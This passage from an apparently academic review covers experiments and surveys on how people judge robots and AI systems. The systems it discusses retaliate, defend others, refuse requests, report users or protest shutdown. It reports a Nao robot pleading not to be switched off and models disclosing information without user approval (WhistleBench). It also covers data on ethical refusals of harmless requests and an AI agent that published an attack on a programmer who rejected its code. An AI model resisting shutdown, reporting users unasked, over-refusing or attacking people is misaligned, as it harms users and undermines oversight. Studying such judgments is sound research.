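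Every participant saw the abuse before the retaliation. The order was the same for both groups, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them. But the results apply only to a robot that has already been heavily abused, and they can't show how much that abuse swayed participants in favor of either victim.

The experiment also had no clip of a robot attacking someone without provocation, so it is unclear whether participants denied the robot the excuse of self-defence or disliked any violence by a robot. The animation experiment in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* favours the first explanation, because participants judged an unprovoked kick by a robot about as severely as one by a human. However, the person kicked was an elderly man, and participants may have judged both attacks so harshly that there was little room for a difference.

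### Testing the theories

Participants who had watched 14 clips of abuse condemned the abuse of the robot about as strongly as that of the human, but they were less lenient towards the robot when it fought back. If moral typecasting is right, they should have been lenient towards both victims.

Typecasting could still explain this if participants condemned the attackers without really seeing the robot as a victim. This is plausible because many of the comments that Yang and colleagues collected were about the attackers' character. A proper test of typecasting would check whether people who thought the robot was more able to suffer were also more forgiving. Bartneck and Keijsers asked participants how much mind the victim had, but did not report whether the answers were related to judgments of the retaliation.

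The theory that blame depends on reasons fits the results more easily. If participants thought that the robot felt no pain, they may have seen less justification for its kicks than for the human's, even if they held both to the same standard.

The dehumanisation account does not clearly predict whether people will find retaliation less acceptable from a robot than from a human, so this result neither supports nor contradicts it.

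Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that a robot fighting back might look like the start of a rebellion. That fear could contribute to the gap, but people who strongly feared rebellion should have condemned the robot whatever the provocation. Instead, participants on average rated its retaliation as more acceptable than the abuse that led to it. The belief that machines should serve also fits these ratings poorly, since it implies that retaliation is always wrong. A minority of participants may still have held either view.

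They also suggest that people expect robots to act rationally and make allowances for emotion only in humans. An experiment could test this by comparing a robot that calmly holds an attacker's arm instead of striking with a human who does the same. If people judged the two alike, they may have objected to the robot's original retaliation because it seemed angry. If they still objected more to the robot, they may think that robots should not use force on people at all.

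They first suggest that people think robots deserve protection from harm but have no right to defend themselves. They compare this to the common view that people may own and even kill animals but should not mistreat them. The comparison describes the pattern well, though it doesn't explain why people would deny robots self-defence. As support, they cite a study of children's reactions to a robot that protested but did not use force.

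### A robot that objects to the closet

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spend about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. Researchers secretly controlled the robot, but 81 percent of the children rejected the suggestion that someone was controlling it. Robovie chatted with each child, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. An experimenter then interrupted the robot's turn and said that it had to go into the closet. Robovie replied that this was unfair, that its feelings were hurt and that it was scared of the dark. The experimenter put it in the closet anyway.

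In interviews afterwards, 54 percent of the children said it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet. Almost all (98 percent) said it would be wrong to do this to a person, and none objected to putting a broom there. More of them (88 percent) agreed with Robovie's complaint that it should have been able to finish its round of the game.

Yet few children thought Robovie should be free. Only 14 percent said a person could not own it, and 11 percent said a person could not sell it. More thought it should be paid for teaching all day (42 percent) or allowed to vote (33 percent).

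The pattern resembles protection without self-defence, but Bartneck and Keijsers overstate how well it fits the oldest children, on whom they rely. They say that slightly more than half of the 15-year-olds thought it wrong to hurt the robot by locking it away or eventually crushing it. But while 57 percent objected to crushing it, only 37 percent objected to putting it in the closet. Among the 9- and 12-year-olds, 57 and 70 percent respectively objected to the closet. If older children are a better guide to adults, confining a robot against its stated wishes may not be enough to make most people think it has been wronged.

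Most of the children agreed with what Robovie said, which suggests that they did not find its protest improper. But the researchers did not ask them directly whether it should have protested. Because every child heard the protest, the study cannot show whether it made them more sympathetic. The study also did not test how they would have reacted if Robovie had held on to the door.

### A robot that asks to stay on

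In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) varied whether a robot protested being switched off. They had 85 people in Germany, nearly all students, plan a week's activities and play a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half, Nao begged them not to and said it was afraid.

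Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot, Nao, switched on, compared with only one of the 42 who heard no plea. Among those who switched it off, the plea increased the average hesitation from 4.7 to 10 seconds. The delay was longest, at about 14 seconds, when Nao had earlier been businesslike rather than chatty. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the sudden display of emotion conflicted with participants' impression of the robot as a machine. If so, the conflict seems to have made them hesitate more than it made them dismiss the plea.

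When asked why they had left Nao on, eight of the 14 people said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. These reasons suggest that some people treated the robot's wishes as morally relevant. But 30 of the 43 people who heard the plea still switched it off. Among people with strongly negative attitudes towards robots, the plea made no clear difference to how long they hesitated.

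The experiment measured what people did, not whether they approved of the robot's protest. Someone might leave a robot on out of pity while thinking its designers should never have made it beg. Participants who left the robot on also weren't defying anyone, because the experimenters had made switching it off optional. The result is therefore weak evidence about cases where a robot resists being shut down by someone with the authority to order it. Nao also left the choice to the participant, and people might judge a robot much more harshly if it took that choice away by blocking its off switch.

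### Replies to verbal abuse

A chatbot can answer an insult with an insult. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, collected 2,441 replies to sexual comments, insults and demands. The replies came from commercial assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and from older and experimental chatbots. Online raters judged the appropriateness of the replies, which the researchers defined as acceptable behaviour in a workplace. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

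| Type of reply | Average appropriateness | Rank among 12 types |
|---|---|---|
| Politely refusing | 0.480 | 1 |
| Not answering | 0.445 | 2 |
| Telling the user off | 0.423 | 5 |
| Flirting | 0.344 | 11 |
| Insulting the user back | 0.341 | 12 |

Raters distinguished between a machine that criticises an abusive user and one that abuses the user in return. The gap was larger when the user had started with a sexualised insult. Telling the user off then scored 0.453, while insulting the user back scored 0.327. The user's insult did not seem to make raters more accepting of an insulting reply.

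But some of the retaliatory replies were vile in themselves. The researchers' example includes a homophobic slur, which most people would find unacceptable from anyone. The workplace standard also favours restraint, and a milder retort might have scored better. Because no human gave the same replies, the scores can't show whether people judge chatbots more strictly than they judge other humans.

The commercial assistants gave the reply that raters liked best, a polite refusal, only 2 to 17 percent of the time. More often they played along, joked or said they didn't understand. These replies date from 2018, so they are a poor guide to what current chatbots do, but raters may well still prefer a firm, polite refusal. If so, they would favour a chatbot that calmly ends an abusive conversation over one that trades insults.

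A sharp reply can still make a machine more convincing to onlookers. Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, showed 311 Swedish pupils a video of Sara, a robot with a female face and voice, encouraging young people to study robotics. Sara says that the future is "too important to be left to men", and a male student insults her. In the version for older pupils, he also says that girls should be in the kitchen. Sara then gives one of three replies:

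- Flat: "I won't respond to that."
- Argumentative: "That's not true, gender balanced teams make better robots."
- Aggressive: "No! You are an idiot. I wouldn't want to work with you anyway!"

Girls found the robot more credible when it argued or retaliated than when it gave the flat reply, while boys' opinions of its credibility did not change. In *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, Winkle, Jackson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 225 adults in the United States, Sweden and Japan. Participants again found the robot more credible when it answered back, regardless of their gender or country.

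These findings are consistent with the low scores for retaliation, because a response can be credible without being appropriate. A teacher who calls a rude pupil an idiot may seem sincere and still be behaving badly. The young people in the Swedish study preferred the argument to the counterattack. The flat reply was unusually uninformative, so part of the gain may have come from giving any answer to the insult. Since the student had attacked girls as well as the robot, some participants may have seen Sara as defending the girls rather than herself.

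The robot's apparent gender may also affect how people judge it. Winkle and colleagues cite research by Jackson and others in which people found it more acceptable for male-presenting robots to reject commands than for female-presenting ones. Researchers who test only one robot could mistake a judgment about women who answer back for a judgment about machines.

The abuser may prefer an empathetic response. In a 2020 Korean study by Chin and others, participants insulted conversational agents that responded with avoidance, empathy or a counterattack. The empathetic agent made them feel the most guilt, and they considered it the most likeable and intelligent. Winkle and colleagues object that its replies were almost always apologetic. An agent that apologizes when insulted may please the person insulting it, but if it has a female voice, it may also reinforce the idea that women should put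 up with abuse.

Asking people to play the abuser is also a problem. Cercas Curry and Rieser criticized an earlier version of the Korean study for instructing participants to insult the agent. Participants who insult on instruction have no real anger to defend and may find guilt easier to admit. A user who meant the insult might react to an apology with contempt, or to a counterattack with more abuse.

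## Experiments and surveys on machines that defend other people

Participants in Bartneck and Keijsers' experiment judged a robot's retaliation more harshly than a human's. One likely reason is that they didn't believe the robot could suffer. This reason doesn't apply when a machine protects a person, because the person can feel pain even if the machine can't. If it was the main reason, people should judge humans and machines more alike when they defend someone else. Researchers have tested this only in part, and mostly with robots. For AI systems that report their users to the police, the closest evidence comes from opinion polls about companies.

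### Eight animated attacks

In *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023) surveyed people in Japan and the United States about robots that use force to protect someone. They define robot self-defence as a robot's use of force to protect a person in its care from immediate physical danger when that person can't safely retreat. They exclude robots that defend only themselves, reasoning that a robot can be repaired or replaced and that danger to humans matters more.

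The researchers recruited 304 people in Japan and 307 in the United States. They excluded anyone who had skipped questions or given the same answer throughout, which left 299 people in Japan and 249 in the United States. Each participant watched eight animations in random order, each eight seconds long, in which a man is attacked and a defender arrives to stop the attack. After each animation, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a statement that began "I can accept the actions of the defender" and described the defender as coming to the victim's aid.

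| Attacker | Attack | Defender | Defence | Country with higher acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Non-lethal | Human | Pushing | United States |
| Human | Non-lethal | Humanoid robot | Pushing | United States |
| Human | Non-lethal | Self-driving car | Pushing | United States |
| Humanoid robot | Non-lethal | Human | Pushing | No clear difference |
| Humanoid robot | Non-lethal | Humanoid robot | Pushing | No clear difference |
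| Human | Lethal | Humanoid robot | Lethal force | United States |
| Human | Lethal | Humanoid robot | Pushing | Japan |
| Human | Lethal | Humanoid robot | Disarming | Japan |

Participants were most willing to accept a robot that pushed or disarmed an attacker who was using lethal force. They were least willing to accept the car and the robot that used lethal force itself, but average acceptance fell below neutral only for the car, and only in Japan. The wording may have raised acceptance, since it is hard to object to someone who "comes to the aid" of a victim.

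When a human attacker used non-lethal force, Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a humanoid robot that did the same thing, while American participants showed no significant preference. Participants in both countries accepted the human defender more than the self-driving car, but the robot is the fairer comparison because a push from a car is a very different act from a push from a person.

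The animations with a robot attacker help to explain the Japanese preference for human defenders. Japanese participants found the same force more acceptable against a robot attacker than against a human one, whether the defender was a human or a robot. They also showed no clear preference for a human defender when the attacker was a robot. They may therefore have objected mainly to a robot using force against a human, rather than to robots as protectors. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

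The American results are less reliable. The researchers recruited the Americans through a website for paid online tasks and removed 58 of them, but only five Japanese participants, which suggests that more of the Americans were answering carelessly. Careless answers would make any preference for human defenders harder to detect. The filter also excluded anyone who sincerely found all eight defences equally acceptable. Men made up 69 percent of the original American sample, compared with 48 percent in Japan. Cooney and colleagues note that men tend to be more favourable towards firearms and the use of force, so the larger share of men may explain part of the difference between the countries.

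The survey extended a 2022 study by Duarte and others from the same research group, who made the eight animations and showed them to people in Japan. Cooney and colleagues say they added new participants from the United States, so the Japanese findings in the two papers seem to overlap and should not count as independent confirmation.

### How much force is acceptable

Force used in self-defence must usually be proportionate to the threat and no greater than the defender needs to stop it. Lethal force against a lethal attack can be proportionate, but participants accepted it less than pushing or disarming the same attacker, which suggests that they also cared about necessity. Each participant saw all eight animations, so most had evidence that a robot could stop a lethal attack without killing anyone.

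Participants in Japan also found a robot's push more acceptable when the attacker was using lethal force than when he was not, and they preferred disarming him to pushing him. Neither difference was significant among the Americans, who reliably rated these two defences above only the car and the robot that used lethal force.

These results don't show that people hold robots to stricter limits than humans, because no human defender in the animations faced a lethal attack or used lethal force. Participants might have been just as uneasy about a passer-by who shot an attacker instead of disarming them. Cooney and colleagues predicted that Americans would accept a robot's lethal force more than Japanese participants would, because firearms are far more common in the United States, and the results supported this prediction. The difference may reflect attitudes to guns more than attitudes to robots.

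The car's low rating is also hard to interpret. The researchers intended the car to use as much force as the robot, but a push from a car can easily kill a pedestrian. Viewers may have thought the response was disproportionate, or found it strange for a car to join a fight.

Participants preferred the gentlest effective response, which fits fairly well with the belief that machines should serve without injuring anyone. However, their average acceptance of the robot's lethal force did not fall below neutral in either country, which is harder to square with that belief, since under Asimov's first law a robot should not harm even an attacker. If people fear machine rebellion, they should feel some unease about any robot that uses force on a human. The Japanese preference for human defenders is consistent with that, but Americans showed no clear preference for a human over a humanoid robot.

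A robot's setting may matter as much as its actions. Cooney and colleagues cite an online experiment by Gallimore and others about a large sentry robot that guarded a checkpoint with a strobe light. Participants preferred the robot in a military setting to a public one, although its weapon was non-lethal. The animations showed no setting to indicate whether the robot was a guard, a carer or a delivery machine, so participants had to guess its duties.

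### Robots that witness violence

A delivery robot may be the only witness to an assault, though it has no obvious duty to protect strangers. Seassau, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Should Delivery Robots Intervene if They Witness Civilian or Police Violence?*, surveyed 80 people online about whether such a robot should intervene and, in a second online questionnaire, 100 people about how it should do so. They considered verbal and physical violence, by civilians and by police, and both wheeled and humanoid robots.

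Participants agreed more with intervention by a human than by a robot, even though they often thought the robot would be more effective, so doubts about competence can't fully explain their preference. They may have seen intervening as a civic duty that belongs to people, or they may have admired the courage of a human who takes a risk, which a replaceable machine can't show. Neither explanation has direct support yet. The samples were also small, so the results for particular kinds of violence or robot need to be replicated.

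These participants seem less welcoming towards robot defenders than the Americans who watched the animations, but they were answering a different question. Someone can accept a robot's help after the fact without agreeing beforehand that a robot should be the one to intervene. Participants in the delivery-robot study also had to consider police violence. A robot that obstructs an officer, unlike one that pushes away a mugger, is challenging someone with legal authority.

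Filming was among the strategies participants preferred. It injures nobody and lets others decide later who was at fault. It may be especially appealing when the police are violent, because the victim has less reason to expect their help and more need of evidence. Police have also seen a use for robots that don't use force. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites a trial in which a special weapons unit spent five months with a robot that carried a camera and a siren. The unit concluded that the robot was suitable for hostage negotiation.

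Victims may not want a robot's help. Cooney and colleagues point out that someone suffering domestic violence might reject it for fear of reprisals later. A recording could also expose the victim to reprisals or unwanted attention. Participants in both studies judged as onlookers, so we can't tell from the findings whether people protected by a robot would be grateful.

### The missing experiment

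People may allow machines to protect others but not themselves, but these studies can't establish this because they differ from the studies of robots that fight back in too many other ways. In Bartneck and Keijsers' footage, the robot hits people who have tormented it at length, whereas the animated defenders interrupt an attack within seconds. The rating scales also differ, so the gap between a score above the midpoint in one study and a score below it in the other doesn't measure how much the victim's identity matters.

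The animations can't fill this gap, because the victim was always the same human. Cooney and colleagues propose varying the victim's age and gender, the number of victims, and whether the victim provoked the attack. Moral typecasting predicts that a child will seem more like a moral patient than an adult man does, so people will be more forgiving of whoever defends the child.

A better experiment would vary three factors: whether the actor is a human or an AI system, whether it defends itself or someone else, and whether it uses mild or severe force. For example, an attacker could threaten a guard or a bystander, and the guard, human or robot, could hold the attacker's arm or strike him. The eight combinations would have the same threat, injuries to the attacker and success of the defence wherever the design allowed, and each participant would judge only one.

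The most important quantity is how much the gap between human and machine depends on whom they are defending. If H and M are the average acceptability ratings for the human and the machine, it is:

D = (H_self − M_self) − (H_other − M_other)

If people deny machines only the right to defend themselves, they should approve of self-defence much more when a human does it than when a machine does, but judge the two about equally when they defend others. If people dislike any force by a machine against a human, the gap in approval should be about the same in both cases. A gap that appears only when the force is severe would suggest a narrower objection to violent machines. Researchers should also measure how much pain participants think each actor can feel, because a larger gap for self-defence could reflect those beliefs rather than a double standard.

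The experiment would need more participants than most of those on robots so far. Suppose the gap is 0.54 standard deviations for self-defence, as in Bartneck and Keijsers' data, and zero for defending others. With n people in each of the four combinations of actor and beneficiary, the standard error of D is 2/√n standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, D must be about 2.8 standard errors, so:

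n ≈ (2.8 × 2 / 0.54)² ≈ 108

That is about 430 people in total, half of whom would see mild force and half severe. If the gap for defending others is half as large as the gap for self-defence, D falls to 0.27 and the experiment needs about 1,700 people. Testing whether D changes with the amount of force would require even more people.

Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. In some versions, the bystander could be another robot, which would show whether people care that the machine is defending someone else or that it is defending a human. Other versions could use a robot that patients depend on. Cooney and colleagues suggest comparing an attack on a nurse robot with an attack on a cleaning robot, because patients could die if the nurse robot is damaged. People might excuse a nurse robot for defending itself just because it is also protecting its patients.

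Researchers could run a similar experiment about chatbots. A user might threaten either to erase an assistant's stored work or to hurt another person, and the assistant might then issue a warning or lock the account. In the human version, a support worker would face the same threats and respond in the same ways. The chatbot scenarios would be closer to the systems most people use than a fight between animated figures is.

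### Warning victims and reporting users

A chatbot can't push an attacker away, but a developer could let it warn the intended victim, contact the police or alert the company's staff. A warning gives the victim time to get to safety and doesn't have to involve the authorities. A police report can lead to the user losing their job or being jailed. If the chatbot alerts staff, people decide whether to report the user. Cooney and colleagues suggest that therapy robots might have to follow a "Tarasoff standard", named after a California court case about a therapist's duty to protect someone a patient had threatened, but their survey covered only physical defence.

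In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that reporting a user is different from whistleblowing. A whistleblower typically has privileged access to an organisation and exposes its wrongdoing, so the equivalent for an AI system is to expose the company that made it. The paper treats reporting a user as an exception to confidentiality, similar to a doctor's disclosure about a patient. Two examples from earlier work show how much the severity of the wrongdoing could matter. In one, a smart speaker records people plotting a terrorist attack. In the other, a smart home detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room and calls the police.

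People could easily support a system that exposes its maker and oppose one that reports a user. The first helps users to hold a powerful company to account, while the second gives a company more power over someone who may have trusted the system. Slavkovik and colleagues favour very strong privacy protection in the home, but their paper is an argument and includes no data on public opinion.

Their proposed rules for reports about companies would also be useful to test. Under these rules, a system would normally report to the company's internal compliance office and could go directly to an independent auditor or a regulator only in urgent cases. Someone would check whether the allegation was consistent with the evidence. Participants might accept an AI system's report much more readily if it had followed such steps than if it had emailed a journalist. Existing research has concentrated on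 how the systems behave rather than how people judge them. Slavkovik and colleagues describe WhistleBench, a set of tests that measures how often language models try to disclose information outside a conversation without the user's approval.

### AI in an authorised compliance role

The experiments closest to this topic suggest that people can prefer a machine to a human to enforce rules. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments. Participants read about a company that had appointed either an AI system or a human executive to check that the company was following ethical rules.

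In the first experiment, the company made athletic shoes. The researchers analysed answers from 259 participants, who were slightly more willing to buy the shoes when an AI did the checking (an average of 4.88 on a seven-point scale) than when the executive did (4.53). A second experiment, with 396 students in Australia, had similar results for milk and T-shirts. In a third, 299 people read about a bank, and the researchers combined their willingness to use it with their ratings of how appropriate the compliance work was. The combined score averaged 5.24 for the AI and 4.21 for the executive.

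Participants in the bank experiment also thought the AI was less likely to have ulterior motives, rating it 3.02 compared with 4.36 for the executive. This difference statistically accounted for some of the AI's advantage. In a fourth experiment, participants saw weaker ulterior motives in the AI than in the human even after reading that the AI or human they were judging had previously put financial gain ahead of ethics.

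The design gave the AI a considerable advantage. Participants learned that the company tied its executives' pay to profits, so the human checker stood to lose money by enforcing the rules. An independent human inspector might have done as well as the AI. The results therefore show that people may trust a machine more than a human with a conflict of interest, but not that they prefer machines in general.

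It is also unclear whether the advantage would carry over to an AI system that reports its user. In these experiments, the company had openly given the AI its role, and the AI was checking a business on behalf of the public. A user who confides in a chatbot usually does not think of it as an inspector, and might also suspect the company behind it of an ulterior motive, such as avoiding a lawsuit.

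People may want a human to receive a report of a crime even if they would accept a machine's help in detecting it. In a British study, *To whom am I speaking?*, participants read an online chat between a crime victim and a police operator identified as either a human or a chatbot. The conversations were identical, but participants consistently preferred the human.

### Surveys on reporting

No national poll or controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how people judge an AI system that reports its own user. The closest survey was about a legal duty on companies. El Shennawy's *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence* (April 2026) reports a survey of subscribers to The Logic, a Canadian business and technology news site. When asked "Do you support the federal government requiring that chatbot companies report suspected violence?",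 77 percent of respondents said yes, 10 percent said no and 13 percent were unsure.

The survey is weak evidence of national opinion. The respondents were subscribers who chose to take part, and the article does not give their number. They answered two months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, when Canadians had just learned that OpenAI had not reported the attacker's account. The article describes the duty as covering "imminent" violence, but that word does not appear in the question as printed. A respondent who supports reporting a planned shooting might not support reporting every conversation a company finds suspicious.

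Some respondents made this objection themselves. One was uneasy about letting chatbot companies decide what counts as an imminent threat, and another doubted that the government could handle all the reports. Experts also disagree about who should decide. In The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence, is there a duty to warn?* (2026), Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, argues that the police, not company employees, should judge whether a threat is credible.

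Older American polls suggest that wording strongly affects how people answer such questions. In Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters say online services should report lawbreakers to the government* (2024), 73 percent of 1,000 people agreed that online services should report people who break the law. In Verasight's *A slim majority say apps should monitor users and report crime* (2023), 51 percent of 2,000 people agreed that such services should "monitor people's online behavior, and report crime to law enforcement." In the poll that mentioned monitoring, 24 percent strongly disagreed, compared with 10 percent in the one that didn't.

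The difference of 22 points is much larger than the polls' margins of error. The polls were four months apart and differed in other wording, so the mention of monitoring may not explain all of it. A company can't report a conversation that neither its staff nor its software has examined. The Logic's question also didn't mention monitoring, so some people who supported a reporting duty may object to the monitoring it requires. Neither Verasight poll was about AI, and people may confide things to a chatbot that they would never post on a website.

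Surveys about privacy support this caution. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, and 82 percent considered chatbot conversations sensitive. In *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (Lavigne, Hayes and colleagues, 2026), 79 percent of a nationally representative sample of 1,454 Canadians were concerned about privacy violations by chatbots.

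People can hold these views and still support reporting. Many people value medical confidentiality but think a doctor should act if a patient plans to kill someone. The Logic's respondents seem to have reasoned similarly, since most favoured a duty to report while fewer than 1 percent said they "greatly" trusted technology companies to protect their personal information. The polls can't show which disclosures people would want reported, for instance whether they would include a confession of tax fraud as well as a murder plot, or how they would feel about a false alarm.

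Researchers could adapt an experiment on human whistleblowing to test whether people punish a machine more than a human for accusing someone who is innocent. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) describes the scenario, by Brotzeller and others, in which a doctor bills an insurer for treatment that patients never received. A colleague discovers the fraud and either tells nobody or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Researchers could replace the colleague with an AI system that the doctor uses for paperwork, keep the four options, and vary whether the doctor turns out to be guilty.

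Researchers would need to recruit people for this, although simulating participants with language models is cheaper. The 2026 paper simulated 200 respondents in each condition for the human version of the scenario, and their responses understated malice and overstated virtue.

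## Ratings and incidents from deployed systems

People who use a chatbot outside the laboratory usually want the answer they asked for, so they lose something when it refuses. Their votes and messages record far more reactions to refusals than experiments can. Evidence about retaliation is scarcer and comes mainly from incidents, such as one in February 2026 when an AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code.

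### Votes on refusals

Chatbot Arena users compare two language models' answers to a request and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The classifier was right on 88 percent of the answers held back for testing.

The classifier separated "ethical" refusals, made on moral or legal grounds, from "technical" refusals, made for lack of information or ability. It also identified disclaimers, which are attempted answers that include an ethical concern or acknowledge a limitation.

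| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals won half as often as technical ones. Many comparisons ended in ties, but the order is the same without them. With ties excluded, ethical refusals won about 14 percent of the time, technical refusals 26 percent and ordinary answers 52 percent. After adjusting for the competing models and for features of both answers, such as length, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

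He suggests that ethical refusals do worse because they seem to moralise or pass judgment on the user. The results for disclaimers cast some doubt on this, because ethical disclaimers also comment on the morality of a request but did no worse than technical ones. Users seem to have tolerated the moral comment as long as an answer came with it. The category of ethical refusals also includes replies that don't moralise. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked about hacking a computer apologises and says it can't help.

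Ethical and technical refusals also respond to different requests, which may partly explain why ethical refusals lose more often. If one model refuses to tell a tasteless joke, the other can still supply one. But if a user asks for the current gold price and neither model has live data, the only alternative to a technical refusal may be an invented figure.

Users were somewhat more accepting of refusals when the request was plainly harmful. Pasch took the requests that models had refused on ethical grounds and ran them through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. The tool did not flag 70 percent of them, including requests for light-hearted jokes and for ways to cheat in video games. Ethical refusals won 7 percent of comparisons and lost 55 percent for unflagged requests, but won 11 percent and lost 43 percent for flagged ones. For requests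 about illegal activity, they won 15 percent, lost 34 percent and tied 51 percent.

Some of that improvement may occur because both models are more likely to refuse plainly illegal requests, and a user who receives two refusals has little reason to prefer either. In the breakdown by category, the figures for sexual and violent requests are identical, as are those for the two categories of illegal activity, although the categories differ greatly in size. This could be a coincidence, but it may be a copying error.

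A vote shows only which of two answers a user preferred. Someone who asks for an insulting poem will probably vote for the model that writes one, but may still think a chatbot is entitled to decline. The 8 percent figure therefore does not estimate how many people approve of ethical refusals. The votes also cannot show whether people judge refusals by AI and by humans differently, because no human refused the same requests. Arena users also chose to spend time comparing models, and some may have been testing the models' limits.

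### AI judges and human voters

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers, to evaluate and train models. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, gave the same comparisons to GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B and asked them to pick the better answer or declare a tie.

| Judge | Ethical refusals: won / lost / tied | Technical refusals: won / lost / tied |
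|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 8% / 51% / 41% | 16% / 46% / 39% |
| GPT-4o | 31% / 50% / 19% | 27% / 59% / 14% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% / 58% / 15% | 24% / 66% / 9% |

GPT-4o picked ethical refusals as the winner almost four times as often as users did. This ratio exaggerates the disagreement, because GPT-4o declared far fewer ties of every kind, which left more wins and more losses. It is more useful to compare how many of those ties became wins and how many became losses.

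On ethical refusals, GPT-4o declared 22 points fewer ties than users did. Its wins were 23 points higher than users' and its losses one point lower, whereas dividing those comparisons evenly would have raised each by 11 points. On technical refusals, it declared 25 points fewer ties, and the division was close to even, with wins 11 points higher and losses 13 points higher. GPT-4o therefore seems to favour ethical refusals in particular. Llama 3 shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Its wins on ethical refusals rose by 19 points and its losses by 7, while on technical refusals most of the former ties became losses.

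Pasch attributes the difference to training, since developers train models to prioritize safety and the models may then favor it in others' responses. He did not examine their training, so this remains a hypothesis. Part of the gap could also arise because the Arena users had typed the requests and wanted answers, whereas GPT-4o had nothing to gain from either response. A person reading someone else's request for a cruel joke might also be more sympathetic to the refusal. Researchers could measure this effect by asking people to judge comparisons that other users had started.

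### What users do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used conversation logs to measure whether people send another message after a model refuses their first request, which votes don't record. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model does, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Users refused by the model Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than other users, but the gap shrank to about 3 points after adjusting for what they had asked.

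The method relies on the randomness in how language models generate text. A model sometimes refuses one user's request but answers an identical request from another. In one matched pair, two users asked Vicuna-13b for the same violent gangster's speech. One user was refused and left, while the other got an answer and continued the conversation.

Kireyev estimated the average effect on the conversations in which the model refused:

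τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Here T = 1 means the model refused. Y(1) is 1 if the user would continue after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is defined the same way for an answer. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one conversation, so the analysis estimates the missing one from conversations with similar wording and a similar risk score. The main estimates use all conversations with some sign of risk, and a check uses only closely matched pairs.

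The logs allowed 13 reasonably precise estimates, some for the same model with different groups of users. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop, 17.4 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The drop was 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version.

This decline may reflect changes in which requests the models refused, how they worded their refusals, or who used them, rather than people getting used to refusals. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced continuation by 7.6 points among ordinary conversations but by only 2.9 points in a sample chosen to include more risky ones. For GPT-4.1 mini, one of the newer models in the analysis, the estimate was close to zero. All of these models are now old, and the logs come from research projects whose users were often enthusiasts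 or testers.

A user's decision to continue after a refusal is also hard to interpret. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals seemed to make users more likely to continue, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the opposite. When these users wrote something after a refusal, 78 percent of their messages repeated or escalated the original request. Another large group sent empty messages, which made the model generate a new reply that often contained what it had just refused to provide. These users stayed because they did not accept the refusal. A user who leaves may be offended, or may accept that the chatbot won't help.

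Both datasets suggest that users react worse to brief refusals than to longer ones. Short refusals from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 reduced continuation by 16.6 points, and long ones reduced it by 9.6. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals won more often when they were longer or closer in content to the request. Neither analysis varied the wording independently, but the results agree with the laboratory finding that people prefer a refusal with an explanation.

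Kireyev's estimates assume that, among similar requests, nothing else affected both whether the model refused and whether the user continued. A phrase the analysis overlooked could violate this assumption, for example if it marked an attempt to trick the model. In six of the 13 cases, only a hidden factor that more than tripled the odds of a refusal could overturn the result, but the other seven results are less secure. The analysis also groups moral refusals with refusals for lack of ability, so it can't test whether users leave because they feel judged.

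### An agent's attack on a programmer

AI systems refuse requests constantly, but it is still news when one publicly attacks someone. Scott Shambaugh described how this happened to him in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) and three follow-up posts under the same title. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and helps decide which proposed changes become part of the code.

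On 10 February 2026, the account crabby-rathbun (2026) proposed a change to make part of the library slightly faster. The account belonged to an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an agent work for long periods with little supervision.

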